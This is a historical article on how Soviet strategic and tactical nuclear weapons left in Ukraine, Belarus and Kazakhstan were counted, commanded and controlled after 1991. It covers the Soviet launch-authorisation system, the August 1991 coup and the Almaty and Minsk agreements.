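# Custody of Soviet nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan after 1991

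## The Soviet arsenal and the four states that inherited it

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, four of its fifteen republics had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia had most of the weapons, and only Moscow could launch any of them. The other three states had more than 3,000 long-range warheads between them. All three gave the weapons up over the next five years, and the last warhead left Belarus for Russia in November 1996.

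As De Andreis and Calogero point out in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (1995), hardly anyone before 1991 had seriously considered that a major nuclear power might break up. Soviet planners had no reason to care which side of an internal border a missile stood on. They chose bases for reasons of mission, geography and protection from attack, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Impact of Republic Sovereignty on Soviet Strategic Forces* (1991), a secret American assessment declassified in 2016.

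### From the August coup attempt to December 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president. The attempt failed within three days, but Gorbachev's government never recovered its authority. Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August, and the three Baltic republics left the union soon afterwards. FAS's *Ukraine Special Weapons* recounts that the Ukrainian government claimed command over the forces on its territory because it feared Soviet troops might act against the republic. Officials in Washington had worried during the coup about who controlled the Soviet nuclear forces. Koch, then on the staff of the US National Security Council, writes that they were still worried after Gorbachev returned, because by September Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all looked likely to become independent.

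The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. On 1 December Ukrainians voted overwhelmingly for independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus founded the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association to replace some functions of the union. Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence, on 16 December. On 21 December eight more republics joined the CIS at a meeting in Almaty, then the Kazakh capital, where the members also pledged to keep the nuclear weapons under single control. Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December.

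### Which weapons stood where

Nobody outside the Soviet military knew the exact size of the arsenal. In *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (January 1992), Norris estimated that it held 27,000 operational weapons, or at least 30,000 including those awaiting dismantlement. Of the operational weapons, about 12,000 were strategic, meaning long-range weapons carried by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarines and heavy bombers. The other 15,000 were tactical weapons for use in or near a battle, such as artillery shells, short-range missiles and bombs. Russia had more than 70 per cent of the strategic weapons, including every submarine-launched missile.

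Ukraine came next, with 176 ICBMs of two types. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, gives the standard figures:

- 130 SS-19 missiles with 6 warheads each: 780 warheads
- 46 SS-24 missiles with 10 warheads each: 460 warheads
- All ICBMs: 1,240 warheads

Ukraine also had 44 strategic bombers and about 600 nuclear-tipped cruise missiles for them, which bring the total to about 1,840 warheads. Many writers round this up to 1,900. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* also gives 1,900 but includes other air-to-surface missiles, which may account for part of the difference. By any of these counts, Ukraine's share was the third-largest nuclear force in the world.

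The figure of 1,240 missile warheads is reliable, but totals differ because of the bombers. Each type of missile has a known number of warheads, whereas a bomber's load varies with the mission, so anyone who counts bomber weapons has to choose a rule. One rule is to count the cruise missiles on the territory, though Budjeryn found accounts that range from 588 to more than 1,000. Another is to count what the aircraft were equipped to carry. De Andreis and Calogero list 40 bombers in Ukraine: 7 of the type known in the West as the Bear with 6 cruise missiles each, 14 Bears with 16 each, and 19 of the newer Blackjacks with 12 each. That makes 494 bomber weapons and a total of 1,734. Norris reached a similar total, "over 1,700", from a fleet of 33.

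Two lower totals come from counting fewer weapons per bomber. American intelligence analysts assumed in September 1991 that every Bear carried only six missiles, which gave Ukraine 330 bomber weapons and 1,570 weapons in all. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) counted bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could (Arms Control Association, 1998). For example, the Soviet declaration under the treaty credited Kazakhstan with 1,360 warheads. Subtracting the 1,040 on its missiles leaves 320 for 40 bombers, or eight each, although some of those aircraft could carry sixteen.

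| Count | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus | How it treats bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START declaration, September 1990 | 1,568 | 1,360 | 54 | Treaty rule |
| National Intelligence Council, September 1991 | 1,570 | 1,226 | 72 | Six weapons per Bear, twelve per Blackjack |
| Norris, January 1992 | over 1,700 | just over 1,400 | 72 | Estimated loads |
| Budjeryn | about 1,840 | 1,410 | 81 | Cruise missiles |
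| Arms Control Association | 1,900 | 1,410 | 100 | Cruise and other air-to-surface missiles |

The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) gives another figure, 3,429, for strategic warheads outside Russia. It uses the same intelligence assessment, whose entries for ICBMs and heavy bombers total only 2,868. The difference of about 560 matches the weapons that the analysts listed for medium bombers in Ukraine and Belarus, aircraft that START did not cover. Counts also vary with the date. Mehuron's *Russia's Nuclear Neighborhood* gives only 1,264 strategic warheads in Ukraine by mid-1994, after the first removals.

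Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s, the largest Soviet missiles, with ten warheads each, or 1,040 in all. It also had 40 Bear bombers with about 370 cruise missiles, which brings the total to 1,410. The American analysts counted only 986 missile warheads there because they left out any not deployed at the time.

The Soviet Union declared 54 SS-25 missiles in Belarus in September 1990. American intelligence counted 72 a year later, and the number eventually reached 81. Each SS-25 carries a single warhead, so Belarus had 81 strategic warheads. Because the missiles travel on heavy trucks, Belarus could give them up more easily than its neighbours could give up missiles in silos.

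Only estimates exist for tactical weapons. START did not cover them, so the Soviet Union had never declared their numbers, and the army had begun moving them to Russia before the union broke up. For Ukraine, Norris estimated 2,275, Budjeryn 2,600, and NTI, an American non-profit organisation, 2,650 to 4,200. For Belarus, Norris estimated 725, while Budjeryn says only that there were more than 100. Apparently none remained in Kazakhstan by January 1992. A few years earlier, there had been tactical weapons in every republic except possibly Kyrgyzstan. American officials did not know this at the time, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

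### Custody, authority and control

Writers often say that Ukraine "had" the world's third-largest arsenal. "Had" can mean several things, and most of the disputes in the following years were about which of them were true of Ukraine or could become true.

Four terms describe different kinds of control over a missile such as an SS-19 in its silo near Pervomaysk, in southern Ukraine. Ukraine has **physical custody** if the missile is on Ukrainian territory and the people who guard and handle it answer to the government in Kyiv. **Launch authority** is the recognised right to order the missile's use. Budjeryn writes that in December 1991 this right belonged to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the joint CIS forces. **Operational control** is the practical ability to launch the missile, which requires the order, the codes that release the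 weapon and the communications that carry them. **Negative control** is the ability to prevent a launch without being able to carry one out. Ukraine would have negative control if its guards could not launch the missile but could reliably disable it before an order from Moscow took effect.

A government can have one of these without the others. At independence the three new states did not have even full physical custody, because the weapons were on their land but the missile crews still belonged to a single force under Moscow's command. Norris reported that under the CIS agreements the presidents of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could veto any use of the weapons on their soil. That veto was a political promise, and it would have amounted to negative control only if the presidents had some physical means of enforcing it.

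### START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in Moscow on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiation and less than three weeks before the coup attempt. Each side had about 10,000 deployed strategic warheads and agreed to cut this to 6,000, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, the Soviet limit included at most 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles, which in practice meant the SS-18. The treaty limited missiles and bombers because inspectors can check them far more easily than warheads, and it credited each type with a set number of warheads rather than counting the actual ones. Neither country had ratified the treaty when the Soviet Union dissolved. By then, many of the missiles were in states that had not signed it and could turn inspectors away.

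The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to transfer their weapons to anyone. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty has no category for a state that comes into existence with another country's missiles on its land. Few governments objected when Russia took the Soviet Union's place among the five, but the position of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan was unclear. This was more awkward because NPT members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty beyond its original 25-year term.

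### What the governments wanted at the start

Ukraine and Belarus had renounced nuclear weapons before they were independent. On 16 July 1990 the Ukrainian parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, adopted a declaration of sovereignty that stated Ukraine's intention to become a neutral country and not to receive, manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. Later that month the Belarusian parliament declared that it aimed to make the republic's territory a nuclear-free zone. Both republics, which had held their own seats at the United Nations since 1945, tried to join the NPT that summer, but Moscow refused.

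The explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986 was a major reason for this. The reactor stood in Ukraine, about ten kilometres from Belarus, and the wind carried most of the fallout north-west. Budjeryn estimates that it contaminated about a fifth of Belarusian territory and harmed about a fifth of the population. The authorities handled the disaster badly, and many of the people who campaigned over it later entered politics, including Stanislau Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist who led the Belarusian parliament when the Soviet Union broke up. In both republics the campaign overlapped with opposition to Soviet rule, so a declaration against nuclear weapons was also a move towards independence from Moscow.

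The declarations were not firmly binding. Ukraine's described what the country would become "in the future" and set no date, and in 1990 neither parliament had any say over the missiles. The Rada repeated the commitment in October 1991, when it badly wanted other countries to recognise Ukraine's independence. By December, Ukraine had begun to attach terms. Its president, Leonid Kravchuk, still promised a nuclear-free country but wanted to negotiate the withdrawal and keep some control over it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapon Bases in the Soviet Union*.

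Kazakhstan made no comparable declaration, though it had its own nuclear grievance. The Soviet Union had carried out some 456 tests at Semipalatinsk, in the east of the republic, and a popular movement had campaigned to close the site. But the movement was close to the republic's leader, Nursultan Nazarbaev, who shut the site in August 1991 with Moscow's consent. Nazarbaev wanted to preserve a common military space with Russia and did not want to hurry the union's end. In December he privately assured the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Kazakhstan would join the NPT, but he soon claimed in public that it was a nuclear state.

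In Moscow, Shaposhnikov and other commanders were content to leave strategic weapons in the republics as long as the forces stayed under central command, but Yeltsin wanted all of those weapons in Russia.

The US government also came to want this, though some of its most senior officials had at first disagreed. According to the National Security Archive, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, told a National Security Council meeting on 5 September 1991 that a voluntary breakup of the Soviet Union would serve American interests. Baker pointed to Yugoslavia, which was breaking up in war. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw an advantage in dividing command of the strategic weapons. Budjeryn writes that Cheney and Scowcroft hoped dividing the weapons among the new states would weaken the old Soviet nuclear complex and help those states stay independent of Moscow.

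Baker's view prevailed, and in a speech at Princeton on 12 December he said that the United States did not want new nuclear-weapon states to emerge and that republics seeking full independence should join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Officials in Washington feared nuclear rivalry between Russia and its neighbours. They also feared that three more nuclear states, appearing just before the vote on extending the NPT, would endanger the treaty. Hardly anyone thought that Ukraine or Kazakhstan would attack the United States. Theft was a separate worry. Cheney remarked on television that if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of 25,000 weapons, 250 would still be loose, but in the end no weapons went missing.

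The United States was less exact about who should command the weapons in the meantime. Baker asked for "a single unified authority" but let the four governments decide what that authority would be, and allowed that they might decide together on using the weapons. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that NATO defence ministers, including Cheney, called for control "under a single authority", and that Baker said a few hours later that "collective participation" would not alarm the United States. Any joint decision would still have had to go through a command system that the Soviet Union had built to run from Moscow.

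## How a Soviet launch order was authorised

The Soviet command system for strategic weapons had two conflicting purposes. It kept the decision to launch in Moscow, so that no commander in the field could fire a missile without permission, but it also had to carry an order to the missiles after an American attack on Moscow. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that the system's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

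Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from three people. Bruce Blair was an American missile launch officer before he joined the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Blair (1992) relied partly on long interviews with former officers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of those forces, wrote a detailed insider's book in 2003. Dill (2015), in *C3*, describes putting that book online from a copy Blair had lent. Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher, edited a 2001 reference book on Russian nuclear forces.

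These accounts overlap a good deal. The 2001 book's chapter on command, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, draws on Blair, Yarynich and one magazine article, and states in a note that "there is almost no information" about the system. The CIA assessment in the Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* also calls the information on Moscow's release procedures "conflicting and incomplete". Agreement between the published accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The general sequence is fairly well established, though some details remain uncertain.

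### From the warning to the launcher

Podvig writes that in peacetime the combat systems were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order until the leadership had sent a separate command to connect them. A warning of attack would normally have started the process.

Satellites watched for launches from American missile fields, and radars around the Soviet border tracked anything that came closer. Together they produced an alarm graded as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The alarm passed from the early-warning troops to the Air Defence Forces and then to the central command post of the General Staff, the body of senior officers that directed the armed forces. Officers at each stage could check it, although the largest alarms probably went to the top automatically. Terminals called Krokus showed senior commanders the size of the apparent attack and where the warheads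 would land.

If the officers judged an alarm false, the process stopped there. In September 1983 the satellites signalled several American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors he thought the system was wrong. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig is more cautious, because the General Staff could at most have moved to the next of several steps between an alarm and a launch.

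That next step was a conference of the leadership. Writers often confuse the code names Kazbek, Kavkaz and Cheget. As Tsypkin explains in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (2004), Kazbek was the communications system that linked everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. Kavkaz was a network connected to it, over which senior officials could talk while they decided. Cheget was the portable terminal, known as the "nuclear briefcase". The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had one. They used it to talk to one another and to send permission to the General Staff, but could not fire weapons from it.

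How many of the three had to agree is uncertain:

- Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that permission takes effect when codes arrive from at least two terminals, though this describes the later Russian system.
- The Los Angeles Times (1991), reporting on a Senate hearing with Blair a month after the coup attempt, wrote that all three had to authorise use, except in retaliation for a nuclear attack.
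- The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* implies that any one of them could give permission.
- Podvig finds no reliable information on who had to take part in the call, but thinks it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone.

Podvig's position seems the safest. It claims the least, and two of the other three accounts are compatible with it.

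If the leaders agreed to prepare for a launch, they sent what Podvig calls the **preliminary command**. This connected the parts of the network so that a launch order and its codes could pass. Without it, an order from the General Staff would probably not have got through. The preliminary command also gave at least one reserve command post the power to order retaliation if Moscow was destroyed, subject to further conditions. Podvig thinks leaders might have sent the command fairly readily in a crisis because it did not launch anything.

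Yarynich's book uses the same phrase for a different order, one that raised the alert level of the forces. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent such an order to about thirty command centres of the rocket forces. One division obeyed it, while the rest recognised the mistake and did nothing, so even in this highly automated system much depended on the judgement of the officers on duty.

The leadership then needed confirmation that an attack was real, and accounts of this step disagree more seriously. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the system would not allow a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a formal "missile attack" signal. A first strike was still possible, but someone at the central command post would have had to generate the signal by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister. The military leadership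 could therefore stop a president who wanted to strike first.

Podvig's 2025 paper puts the decisive confirmation later, saying that the General Staff would normally have waited until nuclear explosions on Soviet territory had proved the attack. The Federation of American Scientists instead describes a policy of launch on warning, under which Soviet missiles would be launched before the enemy's warheads arrived. Podvig accepts that the equipment allowed this but doubts that Soviet leaders meant to rely on it. They had no radars far beyond their borders, so a warning confirmed by radar would have left them very little time, and operators knew that the warning system was unreliable. On either account, the confirmation and the decision both came from Moscow, so the dispute matters less for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan than for the history of the Cold War.

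The final step was the **launch order**, which contained a code that proved it was genuine, a code for the chosen plan of attack, and the release codes that unlocked the weapons. The General Staff sent it through the rocket forces' central command post down to the missile armies, divisions and regiments, and over several backup channels at the same time.

In the first years of the Soviet missile force, the authenticity code was the only technical check. Crews compared it with a code that the General Staff had distributed in advance, but nothing in the weapon would have stopped a crew that ignored a mismatch. Much later the Soviet Union fitted **blocking devices**, locks that prevent the use of a weapon or launcher until the right code arrives, similar to American permissive action links. Crews did not have the release codes and could not launch a missile without them.

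### Authorising and enabling

Many Western analysts thought a launch was possible without the president, although the sequence makes him look indispensable. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* explains why by distinguishing two kinds of control. **Authorising** controls, which include the briefcase, carry permission to fire, while **enabling** controls are the codes that make it physically possible. The newspaper compares this to the difference between legally owning something and possessing it. A president who sends permission exercises launch authority, whereas the enabling codes are part of operational control.

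The military held the enabling codes. Blair (1993), in an article on the Soviet "doomsday machine", wrote that the armed forces already had every code they needed for an all-out strike, contrary to the view of many people that the president had to supply an essential code first. The CIA assessment likewise puts all the unlocking codes with the General Staff. Blair went further in a working paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, an advisory panel to Congress, arguing that the General Staff could start an attack "with or without the permission of political authorities".

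Tsypkin, citing Blair's book on accidental nuclear war, writes that strong safeguards prevented any one part of the leadership from launching a missile, so Blair did not mean that a single general could start a war. The KGB, the Soviet security service, may have been one of these safeguards. Brookings' *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* reports that the KGB and the General Staff evidently shared custody of the codes in the war rooms until after the August coup attempt. The two organisations, which were on poor terms, would then have had to cooperate.

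These claims are consistent if the safeguards worked mainly against individuals and factions. General Staff officers ran the command post that received the president's permission, and the "missile attack" signal could come from the same place. If the General Staff acted together, it could probably have supplied whatever the president normally supplied, but a lone officer or half of a divided General Staff could not. No public document proves this, and it has never been tested.

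The distinction between authorising a launch and enabling it also applied to any republic that wanted a say over the weapons on its soil. If Moscow consulted the Ukrainian president before a launch, or even gave him a telephone on the Kavkaz network, Ukraine would gain a part in authorising the launch but would still have none of the enabling codes.

### The briefcases in August 1991

The attempted coup of August 1991 is the only known time the president lost his place in this system while in office. The fullest evidence comes from Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, the prosecutors who questioned the officers involved. Tsypkin translates parts of their book.

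Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, on the Crimean coast, with nine General Staff officers who looked after the briefcase and its communications. They worked in shifts of three in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house. At 16:32 on 18 August their equipment signalled that the lines had gone dead. The senior officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, still had a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, but the exchange could not reach Moscow either and soon stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and had come to Foros as one of the plotters, told Kirillov that the lines would stay down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew all about it.

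The KGB ran the president's telephones and guarded the gates. The officers of the relief shift spent the night in a military holiday hostel with no radio or television. When they arrived the next morning, a border guard told them that their passes were no longer valid. They learned of the coup from a transistor radio that the guard gave them.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev headed the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal. He heard of the breakdown soon after five in the afternoon, asked for someone to look into it and went home, according to The Moscow Times. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable, but by then Boldyrev had heard about the coup on the radio. On orders from the General Staff, the officers at Foros packed up the terminal, erased its memory and flew it to Moscow that evening.

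Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, had one of the two remaining briefcases and took part in the coup. Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the other, and whether he supported the coup is disputed. Tsypkin counts him among the supporters. *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) did too, but the paper printed a correction the next day. Gorbachev said that Moiseyev had not supported the plotters. If Moiseyev did support them, and if permission required two of the three terminals, the coup's leaders would have had enough terminals to give it.

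The coup plotters seem never to have had the chance to use the briefcases. Tsypkin, following Yarynich, writes that operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases once the president's had disappeared. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself, which made all three useless. Soviet rules provided a spare briefcase for a president's legal successor, but there is no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president who claimed to have taken over, ever received one. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force were also sceptical of the coup, and well-informed sources described an agreement among them to keep the plotters from giving orders to the strategic forces. The air force commander, Shaposhnikov, would lead the joint CIS forces four months later.

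It is less clear whether the Soviet Union could have launched its missiles during those days. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. But Stepankov, whose investigation collected that testimony, concluded that the briefcase was not essential and that control lay with the top generals of the army and the KGB. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet defence industry, said that the General Staff could have retaliated without the president. Blair told the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States that for three days the power to launch rested with Yazov and Moiseyev.

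Most likely, the witnesses were describing different things. Boldyrev's division handled the route by which the president gave permission, and that route had failed, but the General Staff still had its codes and its links to the missiles. Boldyrev's calm on the first evening fits this explanation, though he may have been calm only because he did not expect an American attack that night.

Gorbachev regained his connection only after he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August. He was still legally president while at Foros, but he could not have authorised a launch from there and, if Stepankov was right, could not have prevented one either. Tsypkin blames politics more than technology, because General Staff officers let the KGB cut off their commander-in-chief without resisting. The KGB lost its share of the codes after the coup attempt, and the briefcase passed to Yeltsin when Gorbachev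 resigned in December. The General Staff kept the enabling codes throughout these changes.

### Launching without the crew

The General Staff could send the codes to the missile crews, who would then carry out the launch, or it could fire land-based missiles directly from a command centre without the crews. The Federation of American Scientists places such centres near Moscow, at Chekhov and at Penza.

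Blair told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union developed this capability in the early 1980s, during an "infatuation with automation". Leaders could use it to "bypass the entire chain of command" and fire missiles from silos or mobile launchers by remote command. This kept the decision with the leadership, and a launch no longer depended on crews being alive and willing to obey. Blair also worried that if those leaders became irrational, nobody below them could refuse.

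A backup system called Perimeter was designed to transmit the launch order if the ordinary communication lines failed in a war. Its main component was a set of command rockets with radio transmitters, which would broadcast the order and its codes over the missile fields for between 20 and 50 minutes in flight. Silo missiles that received the signal could launch without any action by the regiment's crew. Blair's 1993 article describes an exercise in which the General Staff activated the system by sending a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlocking codes, so Perimeter depended on the same custodians as the regular system.

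Soviet documents cited by Podvig show that Perimeter never operated automatically, although it is better known in the West as the "Dead Hand", a machine that would retaliate by itself after the leadership had died. Soviet designers did consider such a machine. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, an early plan would have let leaders start a countdown that ended in a launch unless someone cancelled it, but the planners rejected it because they feared that nobody could stop it. A reserve command post could order retaliation only if it had lost contact with the leadership, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leadership had given permission in advance. Even then, a person had to decide. The commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty, but officials have said little else.

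It is not known exactly which missiles in the three new states could be launched remotely. Blair spoke of "many" of the newest weapons. Ryabikhin describes sending orders straight to launchers as a feature of a command system planned for after 2016, and adds that "such operation" is unavailable for the older R-36 and UR-100 missiles, the families that include the SS-18s in Kazakhstan and the SS-19s in Ukraine. That remark may refer only to changing a missile's target in flight, which Ryabikhin mentions in the sentence before. Blair's account of a remote launch capability in Soviet times deserves more weight because it is more specific and closer to the events.

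For the missiles it covered, remote launch put the host state in a very weak position. Even if every officer at Pervomaysk had decided to obey Kyiv, they could not have launched an SS-19 without the release codes. They also could not have prevented a launch just by refusing to take part, because the order could reach the missile without them over any of several channels. To have negative control, Ukraine would have had to disable the missiles in all 176 silos before an order arrived. Blair (1993) wrote that Russia still had firm operational control more than a year after independence.

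### Silo missiles, bomber weapons and tactical weapons

Much of this applies only to land-based missiles. The Soviet Union protected its other weapons largely by keeping them away from the aircraft and launchers that would use them.

| Weapon | Where the warhead was in peacetime | Main barrier to unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | On the missile, in the custody of its crew | Blocking devices, with the codes in Moscow |
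| Bomber weapons | In storage, off the aircraft | Specialist custodians and the need for a release order |
| Tactical weapons | In depots, away from their launchers | Specialist custodians and distance, with locks of uncertain coverage |

The custodians came from the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which had handled Soviet nuclear weapons since 1958. Its units installed the warhead on a silo missile and then handed the armed missile to the crew. The directorate kept bomber and tactical weapons in its own custody. Before one could be used, its staff would have had to receive an order, take the weapon out of storage, move it to the aircraft or launcher and fit it. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board, and believes they flew with live weapons only for nuclear tests.

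Locks on the smaller weapons seem to have been less complete. In August 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Soviet command was reconsidering its technical safeguards, including electronic locks to stop unauthorised people from arming the weapons. The CIA thought that some submarine crews could probably launch tactical weapons on their own. This evidence is patchy and does not show that bombs in Ukrainian depots lacked locks, but it suggests that nobody should assume every Soviet weapon was as well protected as a silo missile.

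Physical custody therefore mattered more for bomber and tactical weapons than for ballistic missiles. Moscow could not load a cruise missile onto a bomber in Ukraine by remote command. That required storage staff, ground crew and aircrew on site, and if they answered to Kyiv, they could prevent Moscow from using the weapon by leaving it where it was. They would also hold the warhead itself and face fewer obstacles to using it.

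The Soviet command seems to have understood the risk. Blair told a congressional committee in July 1991 that the command had quietly removed tactical weapons from depots in the most restive republics. The operation reportedly began in 1990 and was largely complete by the time of the Gulf War. Ukraine and Belarus, however, still had most of their tactical weapons when the Soviet Union broke up.

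## The joint command and the withdrawal of tactical weapons

When Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, someone else had to take over the authority to order a nuclear launch, and the new states had to decide what to do with the weapons outside Russia. At meetings in Almaty and Minsk that month, their leaders put the strategic forces under a joint command in Moscow, promised that Russia would not use nuclear weapons without the agreement of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and set a deadline for removing the tactical weapons. They removed the tactical weapons almost two months before the deadline, but the joint command lasted only eighteen months.

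### How the codes passed to Yeltsin

Yeltsin met Gorbachev on 23 December to arrange the transfer of the nuclear briefcase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Presses Gorbachev for Nuclear Button*. Two days later Gorbachev told President Bush by telephone that his resignation decree was on his desk and that he would transfer authority over the nuclear weapons to the Russian president, according to the American record of the call held by the National Security Archive. Gorbachev resigned on television that evening. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he also signed a decree giving up command of the armed forces and passing the right to order the use of nuclear weapons to Yeltsin.

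The handover was bad-tempered. According to O'Clery's *Remembering the last day of the Soviet Union*, Yeltsin refused to come to Gorbachev's office and insisted that Gorbachev bring the briefcase to him. Shaposhnikov, who was waiting to supervise, had to deliver the message. He then helped transfer the launch codes and the equipment for using them.

The legal basis for the handover was weak. The agreement of 8 December had ended the activities of Soviet institutions on the members' territory, and the Almaty Declaration of 21 December stated that the Soviet Union ceased to exist. When Gorbachev passed his powers to Yeltsin on 25 December, the republics had therefore already abolished his office. The four nuclear states had also agreed at Almaty that the Russian president would decide on the use of the weapons in Ukraine and Belarus, but that agreement still needed ratification. Yeltsin held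 the briefcase for five days before any agreement in force among the four states gave him the right to use it. That agreement was signed in Minsk on 30 December and took effect on signature. The texts are in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994).

The command system could check whether a code was valid, but not whether the state that sent it still existed. The General Staff officers who held the enabling codes stayed at their posts and accepted Yeltsin's authority over the codes' use, though the codes would have worked equally well if the officers had accepted someone else's.

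The minutes of the Almaty meeting gave Shaposhnikov command of the armed forces until the members decided how to reorganise them. Budjeryn's statement that Shaposhnikov and Yeltsin shared launch authority rests on Baker's notes of a private conversation with Yeltsin on 16 December. Yeltsin was apparently describing the new arrangement to the Americans while Gorbachev was still president.

### The Almaty and Minsk agreements

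The two agreements overlap, but they differ in ways that mattered later.

| | Almaty, 21 December 1991 | Minsk, 30 December 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Ukraine | All eleven CIS members |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Russian president, with the consent of the other three leaders | Russian president, in agreement with the other three leaders and after consulting the rest of the CIS |
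| Tactical weapons | Withdrawal from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine by 1 July 1992 | Dismantling of those in Ukraine by 1 July 1992 |
| Strategic weapons | No date | Dismantling of those in Ukraine by the end of 1994 |
| Entry into force | After ratification by all four | On signature |

At Almaty the four states said the weapons protected the collective security of all CIS members, and they repeated an earlier Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They also promised not to transfer the weapons to anyone, except that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could send theirs to Russia for destruction. The tactical weapons were to go to bases beside the factories that had made them, "for dismantling under joint control", a phrase Ukraine later relied on.

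English translations differ on what kind of control the members promised to preserve. The Council of Europe's text of the Almaty Declaration has "joint control over nuclear weapons", while Budjeryn translates the same passage as "single control". The Federation of American Scientists' text of the Minsk agreement has "unified control". Joint control suggests that several governments share a decision, while single control suggests that one authority makes it. Both readings had support in December 1991, and both were compatible with what Baker had asked for. As Budjeryn points out in *Looking Back*, the agreements also did not specify who owned the weapons.

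The consent clause was similarly unclear. The Almaty version applied until the weapons had gone from Belarus and Ukraine, and it did not mention those in Kazakhstan. Nazarbaev told reporters that a separate agreement would settle the question of Kazakhstan's strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Won’t Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*. The Minsk version, nine days later, also named Kazakhstan. Read literally, it gave the three leaders a veto over weapons in Russia too, because it covered nuclear weapons in general. De Andreis and Calogero think that in practice the veto applied only to weapons outside Russia. This seems right, since it seems very unlikely that Yeltsin would have asked Belarus for permission to launch a missile from Russian territory.

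The Minsk agreement also ceased to apply to any state once the weapons had left its territory, so Ukraine would lose its say over nuclear use when it disarmed as promised.

### Whether the veto had any technical backing

De Andreis and Calogero, citing the Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev, describe a special communications network that connected the presidential offices in Almaty, Kyiv and Minsk with Yeltsin's. They compare the likely procedure to NATO's, under which the allies consult on nuclear use if time and circumstances permit. A warning of attack would have left Soviet commanders only minutes, so there would probably have been no time to consult. The network carried only conversation, so it gave the three leaders no physical means of blocking a launch they opposed.

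According to De Andreis and Calogero, who cite Blair, the leaders wanted more than a telephone and asked for a "key" to the weapons on their territory, but did not get one. For Ukraine, this key would have been a blocking button that could stop a launch from Ukrainian soil but not start one. It would have turned the promised veto into negative control.

Such a device would have been difficult to add because it would have had to connect to the launch equipment at every silo and interrupt every channel that could carry an order, including the radio signals from Perimeter's command rockets. In early 1992 the crews who maintained that equipment still belonged to the joint command, so Ukraine could not have installed anything there without Moscow's knowledge, and probably not without its help. Russia had reason to refuse, because a switch that reliably blocked the missiles in Ukraine would have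 given another government power over a large part of the force Russia relied on to deter the United States.

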